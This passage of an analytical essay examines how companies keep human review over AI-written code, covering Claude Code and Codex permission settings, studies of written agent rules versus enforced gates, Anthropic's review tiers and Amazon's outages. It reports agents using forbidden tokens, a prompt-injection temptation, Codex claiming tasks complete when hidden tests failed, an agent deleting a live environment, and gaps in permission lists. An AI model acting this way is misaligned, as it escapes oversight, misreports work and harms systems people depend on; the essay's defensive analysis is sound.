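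For very large changes, the post suggests that one team approve the rule behind the change and that people then check a random sample of the edits. It argues that replacing a function in 10,000 files is one decision applied 10,000 times, so having forty teams each review a small share of the files adds little.

Reviewing a sample of the edits is enough if a fixed script makes them, because people can read the script, run it again and confirm that it produces the same result. The case for sampling is much less convincing if an agent edits each file itself, because the agent may treat some files differently. Suppose 10 of 10,000 edits are harmful, each in a different file. A random sample of 100 files would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and the team would have to read roughly 2,600 files for a 95% chance of finding even one. Sampling works for common faults, since a sample of 100 would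 almost certainly include at least one bad edit if 5% were wrong, but a single bad edit to the login code can be enough to let an attacker in.

Someone also has to decide how risky a change is. The post reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sorts its changes by risk and gives the most sensitive ones seven or more automated reviewers. It counts 131,000 reviews in one month. Sorting is therefore practical at scale, but the figures don't measure whether it puts dangerous changes at the right level.

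The agent is a poor judge of which changes need human approval. GitHub (2026) lets agents make this judgment for issues, the written reports of bugs and requests that accompany a project. Administrators set a confidence threshold, and changes that fall below it wait for a person. GitHub warns that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", since an agent with permission to edit issues can skip the suggestion and make the change. Even if the agent couldn't bypass approval, one that misunderstood the lockout but was confident in its change would make the mistake without review.

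Much of the flood comes from having too many owners. An agent's sweep will reach every owner if a company makes owners mandatory for all directories, but only a few teams if it requires them just for a short list of critical directories. Those teams' files can then go into a separate pull request. The post objects to splitting a sweep by team because the code then spends weeks half converted, but splitting it in two causes less of this trouble than splitting it in forty. The owners of the login code can read their dozen edited files in full, while the rest is approved after only a sample is reviewed.

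## Permission limits in Claude Code and Codex

GitHub's code-owner rules apply after somebody has written the code. A company that wants people to write its login code has to stop agents earlier, when they try to change the file, and the agents' own software can do this. The AI model only requests an edit, such as a replacement for ten lines of `login/lockout.ts`, and an ordinary program on the developer's computer carries it out. That program can also block the edit or require the developer's approval first.

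Anthropic's Claude Code enforces permission limits mainly by comparing each request with a list of rules, while OpenAI's Codex does so mainly by having the operating system make some directories read-only.

### Rules and modes in Claude Code

A team can write three kinds of rule for Claude Code. An allow rule lets it take an action without asking, an ask rule makes it stop for the developer's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the action. Most rules name a tool and a pattern. For example, `Edit(login/**)` covers changes to any file in the login directory.

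Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and acts on the first match. More specific rules don't take priority. If the payment company denies `Edit(login/**)` and a developer later allows `Edit(login/README.md)`, the agent still can't edit the README. Somebody has to change or remove a deny rule to weaken it, which is sometimes inconvenient but safer than CODEOWNERS, where a careless line at the bottom of the file can override the lines above it.

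Rules about shell commands are less dependable than rules about files. Claude Code matches them against the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that the agent usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's wording. In the sandbox, the operating system restricts what a command can reach.

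When no rule settles the matter, the permission mode does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in its version of September 2026, describes six modes. Most of them treat ordinary project files differently from a short list of protected paths:

| Mode | Agent edits an ordinary project file | Agent edits a protected path |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the developer | Claude Code asks the developer |
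| `acceptEdits` | The edit goes ahead | Claude Code asks the developer |
| `plan` | Claude Code blocks edits until the developer approves a plan | A second model decides if auto mode is available; otherwise Claude Code asks |
| `auto` | The edit goes ahead | A second model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses unless a rule allows the edit | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | The edit goes ahead | The edit goes ahead |

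If a developer starts a session with `bypassPermissions` available, both kinds of edit also go ahead in `plan` mode. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated environments such as containers. Deny rules apply in all six modes. Ask rules still trigger a prompt in `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. In `dontAsk`, which never prompts, Claude Code refuses any action that matches an ask rule.

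The protected paths are mostly hidden files and directories. They include `.git` (the repository's history), `.claude` (the agent's own settings), and the settings of editors, package managers and the command line. Anthropic protects them to prevent accidental damage to the repository's state and to Claude's own configuration. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve a write to these paths in advance.

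The list omits some files that are important for reserved code. It doesn't include anything in `.github`, so in auto mode an agent can edit CODEOWNERS or a workflow file without a prompt. It also omits `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. GitHub's protection for its own agentic workflows covers both.

### Writable directories in Codex

Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to any program the agent starts, such as Git or a test runner. Codex therefore doesn't need to recognise a dangerous command from its text. If a test script tries to write to a read-only directory, the operating system blocks it.

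By default, Codex can write to its workspace, meaning the current directory and some temporary ones, and has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories in the workspace, and their contents, stay read-only. The last two hold settings and instructions for agents.

A separate setting, the approval policy, determines what happens when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `on-request`, Codex asks the developer, who can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the session. Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask, and the agent has to work within the sandbox. The approval policy therefore determines whether the agent can edit a read-only directory with a person's approval or not at all, so a team should check both the sandbox settings and the approval policy.

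In Codex, teams can add their own read-only directories with a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* described this feature as a beta in July 2026. Each path gets `read`, `write` or `deny`, which blocks reading as well as writing. A more specific path overrides a broader one, so a profile can make the workspace writable but keep `login` read-only. Somebody could also make a single directory inside `login` writable again, which a broad deny rule in Claude Code would prevent.

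### Adding the login and ledger code

As with GitHub's protected files, neither product's built-in list covers an application's own critical code, so the payment company has to add its login and ledger directories itself. In Claude Code it could put this in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, for sessions that start in the repository's top directory:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
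      "Edit(login/**)",
      "Edit(ledger/**)",
      "Edit(.claude/settings.json)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Edit(deployment/**)",
      "Edit(.github/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

If a developer asks Claude Code to lengthen the login lockout, the deny list blocks the edit, and she has to write it herself. If she asks for a change to a deployment file, the ask list makes Claude Code show her the edit and wait for her approval. The deny list is the closest Claude Code comes to reserving authorship for humans, while the ask list reserves approval. Because the developer approves the edit herself as she works, her approval doesn't replace the review by a colleague that CODEOWNERS can require later.

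The third deny rule protects the other two by blocking the agent from editing the settings file. The file is already in a protected directory, but without the rule, that only means that a second model decides in auto mode whether the agent may change it. In Manual mode the developer decides, though the prompt also offers to let Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session.

A Codex profile for the same company might look like this:

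```toml
default_permissions = "payments"

[permissions.payments]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.payments.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"login" = "read"
"ledger" = "read"
"deployment" = "read"
".github" = "read"
```

The `extends` line keeps the built-in protections. I've used `read` instead of `deny`, in keeping with the Claude Code rules, because an agent that builds the web pages needs to read the login code to call it correctly.

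If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older sandbox setting, `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses it instead of the profile, and the login directory becomes writable like the rest of the workspace. Administrators can prevent this by listing the permitted profiles in a central file.

Central settings matter for both products because developers can otherwise change the settings files on their own machines. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for its in-house use of Codex, administrators set requirements that users can't override. These permit only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, so nobody can switch to full access. Claude Code has managed settings for the same purpose, which an organisation can use to turn off the `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes.

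The Claude Code rules don't apply to Codex, so even a perfectly configured rule keeps out only one agent. Like CODEOWNERS, these rules also can't detect AI-written code that a developer pastes in, and they don't cover unlisted dependencies such as the date helper. OpenAI also includes build steps and other scripts among the files that need care, because people may later run them outside the sandbox.

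### Auto mode and approval fatigue

Developers who have to approve every small action tend to stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Codex reduces the number of prompts by letting the agent work freely inside the sandbox, which OpenAI presents as a solution to approval fatigue. Claude Code reduces them with auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place.

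By September 2026, auto mode was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions on Enterprise plans, or through a paid API key, still started in Manual mode. Developers who had chosen another mode kept it, but saw a one-time prompt asking whether to change it. In Manual mode, the prompt to approve a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a tired developer can approve the command and end most later prompts with one choice.

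The classifier sees the developer's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't see the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't address it directly. Several of the actions it blocks by default bear on human approval:

- deploying to production
- merging a pull request that no human has approved, or approving the agent's own
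- disabling automatic checks
- removing or weakening a test that guards security behaviour, such as login

If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

But the classifier reviews file edits only when they touch protected paths. Claude Code automatically approves other edits to project files, so an agent in auto mode can rewrite `login/lockout.ts` without a person or a model reviewing the edit first. It's unclear how this fits with the block on weakening security tests, which are ordinary files too. Presumably the classifier can catch such a change when the agent makes it through a shell command, or later when the agent tries to commit it.

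The agent can also push its commits to any ordinary branch of the repository, including the main one, unless their contents trigger another block. Earlier versions blocked direct pushes to the main branch. GitHub's branch protection still applies, so the change exposes unprotected repositories but not those that require an owner's approval.

Whether a tired person or a classifier should answer the prompts depends on how often each approves something harmful, and the manual gives neither rate. If a developer who has stopped reading closely misses half of the harmful requests, a classifier that misses a fifth of them is an improvement. The classifier's error rate also doesn't rise with the number of requests it has already handled. But its mistakes may be less varied than people's. A kind of harmful action that it fails to recognise could get through in every session that uses it, whereas one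 developer's lapse doesn't make her colleagues miss the same thing.

This comparison is somewhat less relevant to reserved code. Switching from Manual to auto mode removes a person's brief look at each edit to login code, and nothing else checks those edits unless the team has added a rule. Anthropic warns that auto mode isn't "a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

An ask rule on the reserved directories restores the check. Auto mode may make the check work better, because a developer who gets five prompts a week, all about deployment files, seems more likely to read them than one who gets 200 about everything. This is a plausible guess rather than a finding.

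Codex has a similar reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, approval requests go to the developer by default, and a team has to turn the reviewer on. It handles only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It refuses those it rates as critical risks, and if it fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. OpenAI uses it for its own engineers. As in Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the workspace get no extra review, so Codex can edit any directory there that the team hasn't made read-only.

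### When the boundary is only a sentence

Many teams state their limits in ordinary language instead of configuring them. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push until I've reviewed this", the classifier in auto mode will block a push. But Claude Code doesn't store that instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost if Claude Code has to shorten the history during a long session. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

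An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md lasts longer than a conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it. Anthropic states that instructions in the file shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how many written security rules a team could turn into limits that apply whether or not the model follows instructions.

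Yan's program split the files into lines and sentences and kept 4,661 candidates containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". An AI model marked 870 of them as security rules and looked for a Claude Code control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

Under the strictest standard, 4.4% of the retrieved security rules had a matching built-in control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who had to approve it. Looser standards gave higher figures, so Yan reports a range of about 4% to 16%. The two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, which suggests that the choice of standard matters more than who applies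 it.

The search also missed many rules. In 50 files that one practitioner read in full, it found 63 of 95 security rules (66.3%). The rules it missed were often plain statements or used different words. The 4.4% therefore describes only the rules that the search found, and the rate could differ for the missing third. Most of the repositories were recent and little known. An automated test or some other tool may also enforce a rule that has no built-in control, so the study doesn't show that 96% of security rules go unenforced.

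Many of these rules are hard to enforce. A deny rule can block the command named in "Do not run rails credentials", but enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires reading the content of each commit, which permission rules don't do. Another file has a rule that the backend may read but never write a certain amount in a portfolio. A path rule can't express that because the amount is a database field, not a file.

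Built-in controls can fully enforce a rule such as "Agents must not edit `login/`", but not one such as "Agents must not weaken the lockout". A team that defines its reservation as a list of paths therefore gives up some precision in exchange for a boundary that software can enforce. The danger is that both rules look equally binding in CLAUDE.md. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a rule there isn't told whether anything will enforce it.

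Most of the instruction files in two studies probably give agents little or no guidance about security. Yan cites *Agent READMEs*, which found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. In Yan's own sample, the model found at least one security rule in 201 of the 481 repositories, or 42%. Yan's figure may be higher partly because a single sentence was enough to count.

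### A rules file compared with a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether agents follow written rules so reliably that enforcement hardly matters. The test covered Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run, and turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the rules file alone.

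The agents worked on up to 20 small repositories, each with hidden tests that they couldn't read. Some runs had no instruction file, some had a 278-word rules file about secure coding, and some had a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also met four temptations:

- a service refused a request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have completed the job
- a powerful access token lay in a file the task didn't need, near a documented way to delete data
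- text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address
- a file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't require

For the first three, Dhuri built a gate, a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests without using an AI model. The rules file for these runs included a sentence about the relevant boundary.

Agents made forbidden requests in only 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those.

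These numbers are not enough to tell whether the rules file helped. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was active in every run at those three boundaries with the rules file or with no file, so nobody knows what the agents would have done without the gate. With 15 runs for each condition, three attempts against two is no evidence of a difference. One result does suggest that the file had an effect, though five runs per condition are too few to confirm it. OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs without the file. In the five runs with the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

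The clearest result was on ordinary work, where Codex's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% under the rules file, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The file's instructions were to make payment calls and similar requests safe to repeat, by requiring a unique key with each one, and to do exactly what the task asked. Codex also required the key on routes that the task hadn't mentioned, so the hidden tests, which sent no key, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete after its own tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

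Codex's reading was defensible, and Dhuri accepts that a better-written line might have avoided the loss. The repositories were also tiny, so one misreading could make half of a test suite fail. But the result shows that a written rule can fail without being disobeyed, because one of the four agents understood the same page differently from the others. If the page had said "get a person's approval for changes that affect login", the agents might also have disagreed about whether the date helper affects login.

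Other studies suggest that written rules reduce violations but don't eliminate them. Yan cites evidence that removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns instructions into automatic checks outside the model. It reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. MacIver similarly reports that explicit instructions work "most of the time" with his test-coverage script.

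Written instructions that an agent follows most of the time are good enough for naming conventions, but much less reassuring for login code, because agents make so many changes. If an agent followed a written boundary in 99% of tasks, and a team gave it 500 tasks a month in which the boundary mattered, it would still cross the boundary about five times a month. A deny rule would block those edits with almost no burden on the team.

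A gate stops only what somebody has listed. Dhuri could write down every forbidden request in advance, and the payment company can do the same for edits to `login/` and `ledger/`, but it can't list every edit elsewhere that might weaken the lockout. A sentence in CLAUDE.md is still worth writing for those edits, as long as a person who understands the login code also reads the changes that could affect it.

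## Anthropic's division of its code by risk

A team that can't read every change has to choose which ones a person still reads, and Anthropic chooses by risk. The fullest description is in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, an article by its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, that was online by August 2026. Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. An internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that people call on in the chat program Slack, merges more than half of all code. Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code".

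This reserves approval for people, but Clinton doesn't mention any code that a person must write, and Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs. The approval also comes late. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode, so the pull request is often the first time a person might look at a change.

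### How a change gets approved

Anthropic sorts its code into risk tiers and decides how much of the review to automate for each part. Some entire codebases have "strict human approval processes". A whole codebase is easier to protect than a directory because one rule covers every file in it, but even a typo fix then needs a person's approval. Clinton doesn't explain how the tiers treat shared code, such as a date helper that a strict codebase imports from one where agents approve changes.

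Several agents review every pull request, each with one narrow focus and access to information about past incidents. Cloudflare uses similar specialised reviewers, which it says approve clean code and block serious problems. Clinton prefers several narrow agents to one general reviewer because they don't spread their effort too thinly and one can catch another's mistakes. He also says that they don't share biases and blind spots, but that seems too strong if they all run on Claude, since agents built on the same model probably miss some of the same things. They also all read the same pull request, so hostile instructions hidden in it would reach all of them.

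Other checks don't depend on an agent's opinion. Conventional scanners look for known kinds of security flaw, and further tests check rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". These tests can trigger an extra human review. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where they post comments but a person decides, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't say how well a reviewer must do before it can approve changes.

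Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, which makes it possible to trace a bad approval later. But an agent's explanation of its decision also needs checking. Kainan and Hershman similarly note that a valid signature on a record shows that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true or complete.

People then review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Suppose agents approve 1,000 changes a week and rate 100 of them as risky. If people read 20% of the risky changes and 2% of the others, they read only 38 in total, but they are least likely to read the harmful changes that the agents failed to recognise. The review also happens after approval, when a change may already be live.

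Clinton says that human accountability remains central even for code that Claude reviews and merges, but it's less clear who is accountable. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) counts Claude Tag among the service accounts, which have a single purpose and "no human identity attached". Somebody presumably asked for each change in Slack, and the log shows which agents approved it. But neither article says that a named person must answer for the merged code or understand it.

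### What the review figures measure

Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has grown from 16% to 54%. He credits a rule requiring agents to write a proof that each problem they find is real.

The same two numbers appear in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026). Anthropic said at the time that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". The figures therefore describe a reviewer that helped people decide, and they can't show how well agents approve changes on their own.

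According to the March post, the reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests that changed over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is a low rate of false alarms, although engineers may not bother to mark comments they ignore. None of these numbers measure missed bugs. The most important number for automated approval is how many faulty changes get no comment, because agents would let those through.

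The other figure is the retrospective finding that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It covers only bugs that caused incidents in that one product. It doesn't cover the systems that protect Anthropic's models or limit its agents, which are more likely to be in the strict tiers. It also leaves out security holes nobody has found.

The March post also describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine until the reviewer warned that it would break authentication. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

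### An agent that asked another agent for help

Anthropic also uses an agent that responds when something breaks in its live systems. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. Before deploying it, the security team asked what untrusted content it would read, what it could do, how much damage it could cause and whether people could see its actions. The worst outcome the team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines ending up in a restricted channel.

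In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the responsible person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix, and that agent opened a pull request.

In his August article, Clinton says that a human review gate "caught" this. In July, he had described it less dramatically, writing that a person reviewed the fix and then pushed it to production. Nothing suggests that the fix was bad. The gate mattered because it put a person between the agents and the live system when nobody had planned for the agents to work together.

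Clinton concludes that companies should restrict what an agent can reach and do, rather than trust its instructions or guesses about its abilities. An agent's access includes the other agents it can reach. If the payment company stops one agent from editing `login/` but lets it message another agent that can edit it, the first agent can still get the directory changed by asking the second. The company needs to apply the deny rule to every agent that can write to the repository, or require approval at the point where all their changes arrive.

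Anthropic didn't ban such requests, and its agents now routinely talk to each other in Slack, where people can watch. This makes the final approval more important, because in a codebase where agents approve changes, the same episode could run from diagnosis to merge without human involvement unless someone happened to be reading the channel.

### How Google and Intercom compare

In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), writes that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Taken literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy, because a person approves all the AI-generated code, whatever its risk. But Pichai doesn't say what approval involves, so an engineer could spend an hour on a change or thirty seconds. He also writes that Google's engineers now direct "fully autonomous digital task forces" of agents, which will presumably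 give them more code to approve.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, openly lets AI approve some code changes without human review. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and an AI reviewer approves over 19% with no human reviewer. Any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships the change has to watch it go live, be ready to undo it, and answer for the outcome.

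| Company | Who writes the code | Who approves it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI generates 75% of new code | Engineers | Pichai doesn't say |
| Anthropic | Claude writes about 80% of merged code | People in the strict tiers; agents may approve elsewhere, with sampled human checks | People, but Clinton doesn't say which |
| Intercom | Agents drive over 93% of pull requests in two main codebases | AI alone for over 19% of pull requests | The engineer who ships the change |

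Intercom's reviewer refuses changes that are too large, complex or broad. This encourages small changes, which are easier to check and undo. But size is a poor predictor of harm. A one-line edit that confuses seconds with milliseconds can disable the login lockout, and a size limit wouldn't flag it for human review. Intercom has to rely on its reviewer to catch such errors, which it sometimes does. In a test on old pull requests, it found that a harmless-looking text edit contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code.

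Intercom argues that the change has made it safer. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. In a pilot of over 100 automatically approved pull requests, engineers didn't have to revert (undo) any. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of those written by people.

These results are encouraging but inconclusive. With no reverts in about 100 changes, the true revert rate could still be as high as 3%. The comparison of revert rates groups changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. People now write so few changes that the ones they do write are probably unusual, and perhaps harder. Downtime fell during a company-wide effort to double productivity, so the fall can't all be attributed to automated approval. Still, downtime would probably have risen if automated approval were letting through many obviously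 broken changes.

### The case for tiers

Suppose the payment company's reviewers have 40 hours a week for 400 pull requests. They can spend six minutes on each, or 48 minutes on each of the 50 that touch reserved code if they read only those. I think this is a strong argument for concentrating on reserved code when reviewers would otherwise glance quickly at everything. Anthropic said in March that many of its customers' pull requests were getting "skims", and Intercom worries about people approving changes without properly reading them.

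Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* adds that reviewers at the web-hosting company had often merged changes without commenting. It argues that most changes in a mature codebase need somebody or something to verify that they work, but don't need a discussion about what to build. Human review may still have been useful when reviewers approved changes silently, because a developer may take more care when she knows a colleague will look.

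### Who draws the line

Anthropic has a conflict of interest in setting its own tiers, because it can ship faster whenever it takes a codebase out of the strict ones. Clinton doesn't name the codebases that need human approval, define "truly critical" or say how much of the merged code falls in each tier. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a map of the least-reviewed code would help an attacker. But it means that outsiders can't tell whether the strict tiers cover half of Anthropic's code or 2% of it.

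Anthropic also seems to have changed which code needs a person's approval. In March, approval was "still a human call". In July, Clinton wrote that code from the Claude Tag system got "a human review before anything lands". The August article describes agents approving changes and people checking a sample. The July statement may have been imprecise, or a different internal system may already have been approving some changes in March. It isn't possible to tell from Anthropic's published accounts.

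Anthropic's advice to customers is also mixed. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* says companies should reserve human review for "regulated and critical code". Yet its instructions still call for a code owner to approve pull requests, and say that an AI reviewer's findings should neither approve nor block a change by themselves. A customer who followed those instructions would have a stricter system than the one Clinton describes at Anthropic.

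Moving the line may be reasonable if AI reviewers improve, because people who review low-risk changes have less attention for the login code. But Claude also helps judge risk at an earlier stage. Anthropic's security team used to review project designs, and now lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. If Claude underestimates a project's risk, the security specialists who might have objected may never see the design.

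### Later changes and outside checks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, mentions automated review of infrastructure code before it merges. It also says the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents. The post doesn't say whether a person must also approve infrastructure changes, which could affect the machines and controls that agents depend on.

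The post followed incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic admits that, for most tests, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a September letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Although code review differs from security testing, Anthropic also supervises its automated approvals by checking a sample afterwards. A security hole that causes no outage could go unnoticed in the same way.

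Human checks can fail even when the automated ones work. Anthropic says in its post that its monitors flagged some faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models), but that human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings.

Anthropic plans an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but that review concerns the test incidents and so probably won't examine the code tiers. Intercom has gone a little further by consulting its auditor, Schellman, about whether its automated approvals and their records meet security and privacy standards. Such an audit can confirm that the company followed its process, but it is weaker evidence that the AI reviewer made the right decisions. To let outsiders judge more without helping attackers, Anthropic could publish the share of merged code in each tier, the size of the sample that humans review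 and the number of bad approvals found in it.

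## Amazon's outages and the order for senior approval

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, newspapers reported that junior and mid-level engineers there now needed a senior engineer's approval for any change they made with AI's help. Amazon denies introducing that rule. It also disputes how much AI had to do with the outages, so its account of most of these events differs from the newspapers' account.

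### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Amazon launched its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. That November, two senior vice presidents told engineers in a memo that Kiro was now the recommended tool, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon confirmed the memo.

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention.

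Amazon blamed "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

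The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage mostly agree. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times had already reported the company's view that a person was at fault. The accounts differ on which factor to call the cause. For a team that wants to reserve code, the permissions are the more useful factor, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever she can. A prompt asking the same engineer for authorisation doesn't involve a second person. Amazon also doesn't say whether she approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off.

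Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Read literally, this means a colleague checks who gets access to live systems. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, takes it to mean that a colleague reviews every AI-generated change to those systems, which would be a far more demanding requirement.

### The retail outages of March 2026

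Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March, as Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports. Details of two of them come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised:

- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents named Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the triggers.
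- On 5 March, an outage of about six hours cost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had deployed a change to the live site without using the formal process for documenting and approving it.

Amazon answered on 11 March that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, presumably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have.

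Amazon's claim that AI was "unrelated" is hard to accept for the outage in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice, although the old wiki and the missing limits also contributed. But if the rest of Amazon's account is right, requiring people to write critical code wouldn't have prevented any of these outages, because AI hadn't written the code. The outage that lost over 50 times as many orders as the other came from a change that skipped approval, and nothing in the reported documents ties it to AI.

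### The briefing note and the reported rules

Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" that involved "Gen-AI assisted changes" and had a "high blast radius", meaning each failure affected a large part of the business. The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI that still lacked settled practices and safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

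Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg says the Financial Times saw both versions, while Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* says CNBC reported the deletion. The edit could mean that the claim was wrong or embarrassing. Amazon says the meeting was routine. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* says attendance was normally optional but Amazon made it compulsory this time.

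According to the same Financial Times report, Dave Treadwell, one of the two executives who had signed the Kiro memo, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers don't need such approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

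Business Insider instead reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers working on these systems had to get reviews from two people for a change, record it in an internal approval tool, and pass an automated check against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" in "the most important parts of the Retail experience".

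Amazon's denial is consistent with the reported reset. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and the reset reportedly covers every change to the listed systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes parts of a company statement. In those parts, Amazon again disputes the senior sign-off rule but doesn't dispute the reset.

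The reset is also the better rule. A company can look up whether a change touches one of 335 systems, but it usually has to ask the engineer whether AI helped. A junior engineer who is short of time might not mention it, or might not count a tool's answer to a question as assistance. The wiki incident was unclear in this way, because the AI tool gave the advice and a person acted on it. Where most engineers use AI every week, a rule for AI-assisted changes also soon covers most changes, including those to the help pages.

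### What is known about the pressure at Amazon

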